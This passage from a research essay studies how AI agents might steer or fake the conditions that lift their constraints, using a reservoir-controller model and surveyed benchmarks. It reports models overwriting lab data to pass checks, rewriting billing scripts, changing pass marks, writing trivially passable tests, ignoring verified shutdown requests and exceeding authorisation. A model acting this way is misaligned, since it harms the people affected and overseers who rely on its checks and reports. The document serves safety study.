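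Suppose an official declares the reservoir emergencies, and the controller sends the official a daily report. The designers assume that the official goes by the water level, so they draw these paths:

- first step → water level → declaration → permission → executed release → utility
- report → points for punctuality → utility

No directed path runs from the report through the permission to the utility, so they conclude that the controller has no incentive to slant its reports. But the official also reads the reports, which adds a third path:

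- report → official's beliefs → declaration → permission → executed release → utility

The complete diagram admits a control incentive on the official's beliefs, the declaration and the permission. If an alarming report leads to a declaration in a safe season, the controller gains 10 points without losing h.

The effect of the omission depends on which part of the diagram the designers cut. If they cut only the arrow from the water level to the declaration, the path through persuasion stays open. Holding the permission itself fixed closes that path, unless the designers estimate the default permission from the official's forecasts, which the controller can influence. Farquhar and colleagues warn that beliefs and other psychological states can be hard to observe, so the designers might not notice this influence.

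A faulty sensor raises a similar problem. Suppose the gauge sticks and shows an emergency in 9 of the 90 seasons that are safe when the controller carries on. The controller can report the fault and have it repaired. The designers' diagram has an arrow straight from the emergency to the permission and omits the gauge, so the decision to report the fault leads only to the repair bill. The test finds no path from that decision through the permission. The real path is:

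- decision to report → gauge → permission → executed release → utility

Keeping quiet gains the controller an average of 0.9 points per season, because it floods in 9 seasons when it should not. If the controller could not repair or otherwise affect the gauge, the fault would still cause those unjustified floods, but the test would correctly show no incentive.

Even if the diagram includes every variable, the result can depend on what its author counts as the agent. Carey describes a Q-learning system that acts once and changes the next state of its environment, which determines its reward. If the whole system is the agent, a path runs from its action through the next state to the reward, so it may have an incentive to control that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in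 both cases, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

### Penalising the effect itself

Designers can instead penalise the agent for changing the variable, whatever its reason. Such a penalty is an impact measure. The agent maximises

U − λ × d(W, W′),

where U is its ordinary utility, W is the variable, W′ is the value the variable would have had under a baseline, d is the distance between them and λ sets the size of the penalty. Carey points out that this creates a control incentive on W, because the agent now gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. A path-specific objective does the reverse, removing the incentive and letting the variable drift.

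Carey recommends path-specific objectives, which still let users discover new interests, when the concern is deliberate manipulation. He thinks impact measures are more suitable when designers know how the variable should behave and want the agent to resist other influences too, such as political activists who post extremist content.

The table shows both methods applied to the reservoir with the turbine, where holding water back earns 2 points before counting any effect on permission. The penalty applies in every season where carrying on would have changed whether an emergency occurred.

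| Method | Holds water back | Releases water early |
|---|---|---|
| Original exception | h below 12.5 | h above 22.5 |
| Permission held fixed | h below 2.5 | h above 12.5 |
| Original exception, penalty of 13 | Never | h above 35.5 |
| Permission held fixed, penalty of 3 | Never | h above 15.5 |

Holding the permission fixed leaves the turbine's effect in place when h is low. A penalty can stop that effect, but it also discourages the agent from preventing emergencies, because averting one counts as an impact. Combining the two methods allows a much smaller penalty, because it has to outweigh only the benefit of the electricity, not that of the permission too. Designers could also penalise only additional emergencies, if they were sure which direction of change was harmful.

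The baseline used to measure an agent's effects can create new incentives. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces one common baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, to Armstrong and Levinstein. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poorly chosen baseline can lead to interference, where the agent blocks changes it didn't cause, or to offsetting, where it undoes the effects of its own work. For example, a reservoir controller that offsets might avert an emergency and later cause one to bring the season back to its baseline.

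A stepwise baseline reduces offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state. But the agent then gets no penalty for harm that would also follow from doing nothing. If the reservoir overflows when nobody touches the gates, the controller can leave them shut without penalty. For a self-driving car, following the road would be a better baseline than inaction, but such baselines are hard to define for all tasks.

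The result also depends on how distance from the baseline is measured. Relative reachability measures how many states the agent can no longer reach, compared with the baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) places it in the same family as attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could pursue other goals. An emergency that permits flooding gives the controller more options, so a measure that counts only lost options could leave out the permission.

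### Comparing how often the trigger occurs

For a particular trigger, designers can measure the agent's remaining influence by running the trained agent, the default policy and a random policy under the same conditions. The table shows the number of emergencies in 100 seasons at the reservoir when h is 1. It also includes a controller trained with flooding always forbidden.

| Policy | Without the turbine | With the turbine |
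|---|---|---|
| Default: carry on | 10 | 10 |
| Random first step | 34 | 34 |
| Trained with the original exception | 90 | 90 |
| Trained with the permission held fixed | 10 | 90 |
| Trained with flooding always forbidden | 10 | 90 |

The difference between the random policy and the default shows that the trigger is unstable. Even if the two had matched, the trigger might have been unstable, because a competent agent can have effects that random behaviour doesn't, as the accurate recommenders did. Comparing the trained agent with the default measures the agent's whole effect. With the turbine, the controller whose permission is held fixed causes as many emergencies as the one that may never flood, which points to the electricity as the cause.

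Small effects take a lot of data to detect. Designers would need nearly 4,000 independent seasons under each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an emergency rate of 12 per cent from one of 10 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Replaying the same weather under both policies in a simulator would reduce that number.

Designers should count permissions as well as real emergencies, because a stuck gauge or a misled official can lead to more permissions without any more emergencies. They don't need a complete causal diagram, but the test environment has to contain the routes by which the agent could affect the trigger. A simulator based on the designers' first diagram would not include an official who could be persuaded by the reports, so they would have to test those reports on real officials.

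## What each method costs in performance and in preventing emergencies

Removing the controller's incentive to steer may stop it from preventing floods as well as causing them, or may require a model of the river that its designers cannot build. These drawbacks vary a good deal between remedies, even between those that remove the incentive equally well.

### The condition that successful methods share

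Some remedies stop the controller from causing emergencies without weakening its motive to prevent them. In each, the controller evaluates its first step assuming a permission that does not depend on that step. Farquhar and colleagues set this requirement for path-specific objectives, and the reservoir calculations show that it also explains why the other remedies work.

Suppose a first step loses the controller c points and leads to an emergency with probability p, and the controller assumes that it will be free to flood the farmland with probability q. It then expects to score

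10 + 10q − c − ph.

If q is the same for every step, 10q doesn't affect the comparison, and the controller picks the step with the smallest c + ph. This is true whether q is 0, as under an absolute ban, or 1, as for a controller that learns as if nothing would ever block it. The sum c + ph is 1 + 0.02h for releasing water early, 0.10h for carrying on and 1 + 0.90h for holding water back. The controller therefore never holds water back, and it releases water early instead of carrying on once the recorded harm h exceeds 12.5.

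The condition applies only to the permission. If the controller also assumes that its first step won't affect the harm, ph drops out as well, and the controller always carries on because the other steps lose a point.

The table compares the methods at three levels of recorded harm. Y is the counterfactual trigger, with carrying on as the default policy.

| Method | Chance of permission assumed (q) | h = 5 | h = 15 | h = 30 |
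|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exception | 0.02, 0.10 or 0.90, depending on the step | Hold back | Carry on | Release early |
| Value equalised across the emergency | 0 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Whole emergency held fixed | 0.10 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Corrective reward | 0 | Carry on | Release early | Release early |
| Permission held fixed | 0.10 | Carry on | Release early | Release early |
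| Permission if Y holds | 0.10 | Carry on | Release early | Release early |
| Planning as if always allowed | 1 | Carry on | Release early | Release early |
| Absolute ban | 0 | Carry on | Release early | Release early |
| Permission if Y holds and there is an emergency | 0.02 after an early release, otherwise 0.10 | Carry on | Carry on | Release early |

The rule in the last row only partly meets the condition. The controller has no reason to cause emergencies, because q is the same for carrying on and holding back. But q is lower after an early release, so at h = 15 the controller still allows emergencies that it would otherwise have prevented.

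The formula assumes that flooding is worth 10 points more than an ordinary release at every water level. If high water makes flooding more valuable, the first step also changes this 10-point difference, and methods with the same results in the table can then produce different results.

### Four kinds of cost

Suppose an emergency does 30 points of harm, but the objective records only 5 of them. The controller then holds water back under the original exception and carries on under every remedy in the table. Counting all 30 points, with the exception in force, holding water back is worth −9 points a season, carrying on is worth 8, and releasing early is worth 8.6. Switching from holding water back to carrying on therefore gains 17 of a possible 17.6 points. Under an absolute ban the gain is only 16, because the controller can't flood in the 10 emergencies that occur in every 100 seasons.

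The other remedies fail to recover 0.6 points because the controller no longer acts to prevent emergencies. Under most of them, designers can avoid this loss by recording a harm above 12.5 in the objective (or above 22.5 if permission requires both Y and an emergency). This doesn't work if the remedy equalises value across the emergency or holds the whole emergency fixed, because the controller then carries on however large the recorded harm is. The loss grows with the harm. If an emergency did 300 points of harm, carrying on instead of releasing early would lose 22.2 points a season.

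At h = 15, the better remedies also seem to reduce performance, but the scores leave out the farmers' losses. A controller with a corrective reward releases early and scores 8.9 before compensation, compared with 9.5 when it carries on under the original exception. Releasing early spares the farmers 8 floods in every 100 seasons, so it is the better choice if they lose more than 7.5 points per flood.

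An absolute ban prevents the controller from using the exception even when it is justified. At a true harm of 30, an early release is worth 8.4 points under the ban instead of 8.6. The difference is small because only 2 emergencies remain in 100 seasons, and flooding adds only 10 points in each. If flooding also prevented a dam failure with a 500-point penalty, the ban would lower the score by another 10 points a season.

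Making permission depend on Y alone causes the opposite error. An early release then scores 9.4, but 0.8 of that comes from flooding the farmland in the 8 seasons when the controller has just averted an emergency.

Every method that meets the shared condition also removes some useful motives. Suppose the gauge sticks at a safe level in half of all real emergencies. Under the original exception, the controller gains from repairing the gauge, because it can then flood when it should. If the permission it assumes can't depend on the repair, the controller gains nothing from the repair, so the designers have to arrange it themselves.

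Blocked attempts at forbidden acts are a third source of loss. At h = 30, a controller that plans as if flooding were always allowed releases water early, then tries to flood in all 98 seasons without an emergency. If the filter turns each attempt into an ordinary release, the controller loses nothing. If each blocked attempt loses a point through delay, its average falls from 8.6 to 7.62. The loss was larger in Langlois and Everitt's oversight test, where Q-learning averaged 4.4 points less than a policy that never attempted the forbidden exploit.

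The fourth drawback is the modelling that most of the methods require. An absolute ban requires no counterfactual. A corrective reward requires an estimate of what the permission is worth, and Y requires a simulation of the default policy. A path-specific objective requires a causal diagram and an estimate of the permission that would have followed the default. A controller that learns as if it were always allowed to flood needs experience of flooding in ordinary seasons, which in practice requires a simulator.

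Computing time may be the smallest burden of path-specific scoring. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment, the method added little training time and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the experimenters already had a complete simulation of the users. They note that an agent can't calculate the objective itself when it can't observe some of the delicate variables, although designers who can observe them may calculate it for the agent. Designers also have to decide which variables count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

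Hudson's method needs a predictor that estimates what the agent would earn by refusing an update. Training the predictor for accuracy may lead it to push the agent towards actions whose results are easier to predict. Hudson suggests using two predictors in a zero-sum contest, so that neither gains by influencing the agent's choice.

A lower score can mean that a method is working. Farquhar and colleagues' ice cream agent earned 1 instead of 10 because, as intended, it would not push a person into a river. Approval ratings can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes rate conversations favourably even when the assistant's replies could disempower them, for example by making a value judgement on their behalf. It also found that a preference model, which scores responses during an assistant's training, sometimes favoured such replies over available alternatives. An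 assistant trained to avoid this influence might therefore receive less approval without serving people any worse, though this is an inference from the findings.

### When forbidding influence leaves only inaction

The simplest way to prevent steering might be to forbid the agent from influencing the trigger at all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines the equivalent rule for human preferences. In its model, the reward function R_θ depends on a person's cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. The AI system can change θ, so designers must choose which of the person's possible evaluations the system should satisfy.

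In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will expose him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his initial ratings won't expose him, but if he starts out as a believer, it keeps him a believer even if he later changes his mind.

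Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found faults in all of them. Some give the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy.

One of the cautious objectives lets the system maximise a person's ratings only if their reward function develops exactly as it would have without the system. In most of the examples, inaction was the only optimal policy under this objective. The objective also rules out beneficial influence, which may be the main reason to build a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

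Another objective permits influence that is unambiguously desirable. A policy π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the total reward expected under R_θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that qualify, designers pick one that they can't improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. This protects every version of the person, but when the versions disagree strongly, as Bob's do, inaction may again be the only policy that qualifies.

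Both rules can be applied to the reservoir, but the comparison is an inference because a trigger changes which acts are allowed, not what anyone values. Carrying on counts as inaction here. A controller that may not influence emergencies has to keep them at 10 in 100 seasons, so it always carries on. At h = 30 it loses 0.6 points, the same as when designers equalise value. Forbidding influence on the permission alone wouldn't help, since fewer emergencies also mean fewer permissions. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because it removes the motive to change the permission but still lets the permission change.

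The rule about unambiguous desirability does better. Suppose we replace the person's reward functions with two scores, one for a reservoir where flooding is always forbidden and one where it is always allowed. On both scores, an early release beats carrying on when h exceeds 12.5, and holding back never does. The controller can therefore prevent emergencies but not cause them. The rule has a downside only if the two scores disagree. If flooding is valuable only at high water, they disagree about an early release when h is between 12.5 and 22.5, and the controller has to carry on.

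Using a default as the standard doesn't remove every bad influence either. Carroll and colleagues count Farquhar and colleagues' method among those that evaluate outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the system. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he will dislike the life if he does. An assistant that follows the preferences he would have had without it urges him to become a poet and leaves him unhappy.

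Designers might instead limit how far ahead an agent plans. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can remove influence that takes many steps or pays off late, but can also leave that influence's long-term harms out of the agent's planning. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait makes users distrust it. A reservoir controller that considered only the points lost on its first step would always carry on, because both the permission and the flood would fall outside its horizon.

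Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between building cautious systems that may do little and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the second approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape people's preferences, so designers should measure and constrain that influence over time.

Applied to an exception, a constraint of this kind might let the controller change the number of emergencies by at most 8 in 100 seasons. The controller could then release early every season. But under the original exception with h at 5, it could instead hold water back in one season out of ten, which would raise the number of emergencies from 10 to 18. A limit on the total therefore leaves the incentive in place. Designers could also limit how much each choice changes the chance of an emergency. This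 would rule out holding water back, which raises that chance by 80 percentage points.

### Performance after the event

Hudson claims that the corrigibility transformation removes the incentive to avoid updates "at no cost to performance", but the guarantee covers only the reward the agent expects up to the first update request. Hudson adds that performance may improve, since the agent no longer spends resources blocking updates. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal would lead to more reward under the original goal if that goal were sure to survive every update.

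This is a reasonable standard for shutdown. Nobody wants the agent to reduce the number of shutdown requests, and people who request shutdown have chosen to give up the reward the agent would have earned afterward. But Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update.

The standard is much less informative about exceptions. If the update is a ban on flooding, it arrives in the first season without an emergency, which is usually the very first season. The theorem doesn't cover what the controller earns after that. The controller still prevents emergencies when h is above 12.5, because its predictions include the harm, but that depends on the objective, not the guarantee.

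Because the emergency changes the rules, designers might treat it as the update. The controller would then value each step as though it could refuse the emergency. Its predictions would leave out the harm, so it would always carry on and do nothing to prevent the emergency.

A measure that stopped at the first emergency would not reveal the mistake, because until then a controller that carries on earns 10 points a season and one that releases early earns only 9. If seasons are independent, the first emergency comes after an average of 10 seasons for the controller that carries on and 50 for the one that releases early. Over 100 seasons, with emergencies included and a true harm of 30, the controller that releases early earns 860 points and the other earns 800.

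## Whether the results carry over to language-model agents

The reservoir controller picks the plan that scores highest under a rule its designers wrote. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and acts by calling software tools. Developers train the model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards, and a user later gives it a goal in words. The agent's behavior in a new situation, unlike the controller's, depends on habits learned in training, which may not match what the rewards favored.

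### What training rewards and what a model learns

Incentive analysis still applies to the training, and developers can do it before they train anything. For example, in a simulated reservoir with the recorded harm h at 5, training under the original exception would strengthen whatever led the model to hold water back, while training with a corrective reward would weaken it.

Such calculations aren't enough to predict how the finished model will behave, because training acts only on behaviour that the model tries. A model could also learn to steer from something other than the reservoir, such as text about people who engineer excuses, or another training task in which bringing about an exception increased its reward. A corrective reward at the reservoir might not remove that habit elsewhere.

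Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, report an accident that shows how much a model's earlier tendencies can matter. They trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise loan applications and then decide on them, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality in the summary. In one experiment they got the sign wrong and rewarded mentions instead. The model still passed nationality along in disguised form rather than mentioning it openly, even though open mentions would now have earned a reward. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which limited what it tried.

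### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Holding water back in order to flood later fits this description, because the first step loses a point and is worth taking only for the sake of the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier step. MONA rewards step i only with

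rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ,

where rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper shows that when a MONA agent chooses a step, it has an instrumental control incentive, as described earlier, on the current state, immediate reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has this incentive on all of them.

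In the reservoir example, again by inference, the overseer would approve of first steps according to the harm they are likely to prevent, and give no credit for permission to flood. Training would then not reinforce steering. But the overseer's judgement replaces h, so if the overseer overlooks the risk of floods, the approval doesn't reward the model for preventing them. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about a step.

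Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Coding.** The model wrote tests for a program, then the program itself. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. In ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
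- **Loans.** In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model hinted at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and its score fell sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap made little difference.
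- **A camera.** In a grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at each step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the fully myopic agent didn't.

The camera comes closest of the three to being an exception, because the agent interferes with a sensor that would end its chance to earn more, much as a reservoir controller might hide the end of an emergency.

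MONA lowers measured reward. In the coding setting this was no real loss, since the extra reward came from bad tests. It could be a real loss in other settings, because a MONA agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and proved brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

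The method fails if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the final decision in each case, and the score of that decision served as the approval given to the trained model. The trained model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model could infer the applicant's nationality. A reservoir overseer who approved of first steps because similar seasons had ended with high scores would restore the incentive in the same way.

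MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. If one command both alters the gauge reading and opens the gates, there is no later reward to cut off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that a model may still attempt multi-step hacks even when the reward for them is removed.

### Agents that alter the conditions they must meet

Training doesn't guarantee how a model will behave, so researchers have to test the finished models. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 office-like tasks in which meeting a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each task came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only stated the target and why it mattered. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or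 more counted as a violation.

Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25 per cent. Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. Seven of the 11 models that committed violations recognised at least 82 per cent of their own as unethical when they judged them later. No human checked the scores, although in 96.5 per cent of runs at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was a violation.

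In one task, a model did something close to faking a trigger. The task was to recruit patients for a clinical trial, inviting only those whose lab result was 10.0 or below. The target was 50 invitations a day, but the database held only 30 eligible patients and another 25 with a result of 10.5. The model, Minimax-M2.7, treated those 25 results as probable data entry errors, though nothing suggested this, and overwrote them with values between 5.1 and 7.5, after which the eligibility check passed.

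Li and colleagues found that agents often treat a constraint or a gap in the data as a defect to repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to inflate medical bills when ordered to reach a revenue target, but when the prompt only described the financial pressure, it rewrote the scripts that assign and validate billing codes so that more visits qualified for higher payments. In a school assessment task, gpt-oss-120b found that the pass mark was a setting in the evaluation script and tried other values until every student passed. A smaller model from the same family ran the script as instructed and got the true pass rate of 71 per cent.

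These agents changed the conditions they had to meet, but the experiments don't show that they did so to gain a permission. The recruiter needed 50 eligible patients on record to meet its target, so it might have falsified the results even if it had been free to invite anyone. Models manipulated data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal, although the work and the available actions were nearly the same. Diagrams of the two tasks would look much alike, so they would not predict this difference.

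A limited search of research papers found no direct test of whether a language-model agent would create or fake the condition that permits a forbidden act. Existing tests mostly offer a forbidden shortcut. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent an approved route and a prohibited route to the same result, so it measures rule-breaking. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports behavior closer to faking a condition. Its agents invented error codes when no honest answer would satisfy all of their rules. However, an invented error excuses an agent from a duty rather than giving it permission to do something forbidden.

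### Obeying a condition and influencing it

Shutdown tests have a similar gap. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks and measured how models responded. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks and on 50 sessions with real developers, inserting six kinds of request at ten points in each task or session, for 63,000 trials. The models could check a request's digital signature before deciding whether to stop.

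The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the other and 1.4 per cent on the developer sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark. On the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. One received a warning about its token budget that told it to stop, and treated it as a reason to hurry. Such explanations don't establish why a model carried on.

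Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. So would a reservoir agent that always obeyed the ban on flooding but arranged for emergencies that lifted it. The researchers also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so the results don't cover goals that a model might have acquired in training.

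In 2026, developers reported that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) summarises public investigations of one such incident, in which agents kept going after ordinary approaches failed, looked for other routes and shared techniques. This is evidence that capable agents may not stop at a limit. It is weaker evidence about steering, because an agent that crosses a limit has no need to bring about the condition that would lift it.

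Agents also overstep on routine work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four models on 286 tasks and found that they exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9 per cent when the unauthorised act caused direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. If harm also made little difference to whether models bring about the conditions that relax their constraints, telling a model how much damage an emergency does would not reliably deter it from causing one.

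### When the model judges the trigger itself

At the reservoir, a filter outside the controller decides whether flooding is allowed, but language-model agents often have no such filter. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) notes that in common tests of customer-service agents, some tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the written policy forbids. Compliance then depends on the model applying the policy itself. *FAVA* (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found that permissions often depend on the current state of the system and on what the agent has already done. The model then has to judge whether an exception applies, so whether the constraint is relaxed depends partly on what the model believes.

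Models differ in what they treat as permission. Zhang gave three models repair tasks with a test that no correct repair could pass, and told them not to edit the test. A forged message then claimed that someone in authority had approved the edit. With a full set of editing tools, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the test in two of seven attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in none of seven. When told only that another agent had edited the test, GPT-5.6 Sol never edited it. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that a claim of approval can lead a model to relax a constraint. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent treats delay, silence or pressure of work as sufficient authorisation, even without a false claim.

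A causal diagram for such an agent needs this path:

- agent's earlier steps → text it reads later → belief that the exception applies → attempted act → utility

A language-model agent influences the text it later reads by choosing which records to open, what to write in its notes and whom to ask. An agent managing a reservoir might note that the water is "close to emergency levels", then treat that note as evidence an hour later. If designers hold only an official permission fixed, as in a path-specific objective, the agent can still influence its own evidence in this way.

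The agent could also misread the text. Suppose that in training it wrongly concludes that there is an emergency and floods the farmland in a safe season. It gains as much as it would by faking the gauge, so training strengthens the misreading even if the agent has no plan to gain permission.

The corrective reward also works less well here, because it relies on somebody else to register the emergency. Deducting 10 points for each declaration still removes the gain from a false one, but in a real emergency the agent scores 10 − h whether it declares the emergency and floods or stays silent and makes an ordinary release. It therefore has no reason to declare accurately, so designers would have to reward accurate declarations separately.

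The alternative is to take the decision away from the model. Biyani and colleagues' signature check partly does this by letting a model confirm who sent a request. On one benchmark, non-compliance for Qwen 3.8 27B was 47.5 per cent in earlier runs without the check and 11.7 per cent with it. For Claude Fable 5, it was 23.0 per cent without the check and zero with it. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. A signature can show that a declaration of emergency came from the right official, but not that the official was well informed.

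### Varying the gain while holding the harm fixed

An experiment could separate steering from ordinary rule-breaking by changing only how much a permission is worth. A useful template is Zhang and colleagues' set of matched pairs, which varied the harm instead. The design below is a proposal, not a published study.

A language-model agent runs the simulated reservoir. Its instructions give the weather risks, the rule and the scoring, with h fixed at 15. An ordinary release scores 10, and flooding scores 10, 20 or 30, so the permission gain is 0, 10 or 20. The rule allows flooding in an emergency in half the runs and never in the others. The table shows what an agent that maximised its score within the rule would do, and the number of emergencies in 100 seasons.

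| Permission gain | Flooding allowed in an emergency | Flooding never allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release early: 2 | Release early: 2 |
| 10 | Carry on: 10 | Release early: 2 |
| 20 | Hold back: 90 | Release early: 2 |

Steering by omission would show up in the middle row, and steering by causing emergencies would show up in the bottom row. An agent that maximised its score but ignored the rule would release water early in all six conditions and then flood whenever flooding scored more. It would flood unlawfully more often as the gain increased, but its first step wouldn't change. The runs that never allow flooding also show whether a larger number in the instructions changes the agent's behaviour for some unrelated reason.

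The experimenters should also repeat the test with a filter that blocks unlawful floods, so the agent can flood only by using the exception. To detect faking, they could let the agent edit the gauge log while they keep a separate record of the water level. They should count altered readings and unsupported declarations separately from real emergencies.

Recording the agent's first step takes less data than waiting for emergencies. With independent runs, about 140 in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that holds water back 5 per cent of the time from one that does so 15 per cent of the time. Zhang's forged-permission test had at most seven runs in each condition. The experimenters would also need many settings besides reservoirs, because models treated the journal and the grant so differently. A numerical puzzle about floods may also look like a test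 to the model. Biyani and colleagues had other models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged at least 0.95 for the benchmark tasks and 0.79 for recorded developer sessions, so the test would be more convincing if it were embedded in real work.

Developers could use the same design to test the remedies by training separate copies of a model with the original score, a corrective reward or MONA, then testing each copy on triggers that were not in its training. Success at the reservoir alone would not show that a remedy works elsewhere, since Cullen and colleagues' training against influencing shutdown carried over only partly to new prompts. The instructions should also not tell the agent to leave the trigger alone, because a similar instruction in Hudson's coding test made it impossible to distinguish obedience from the effect of the changed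 goal.
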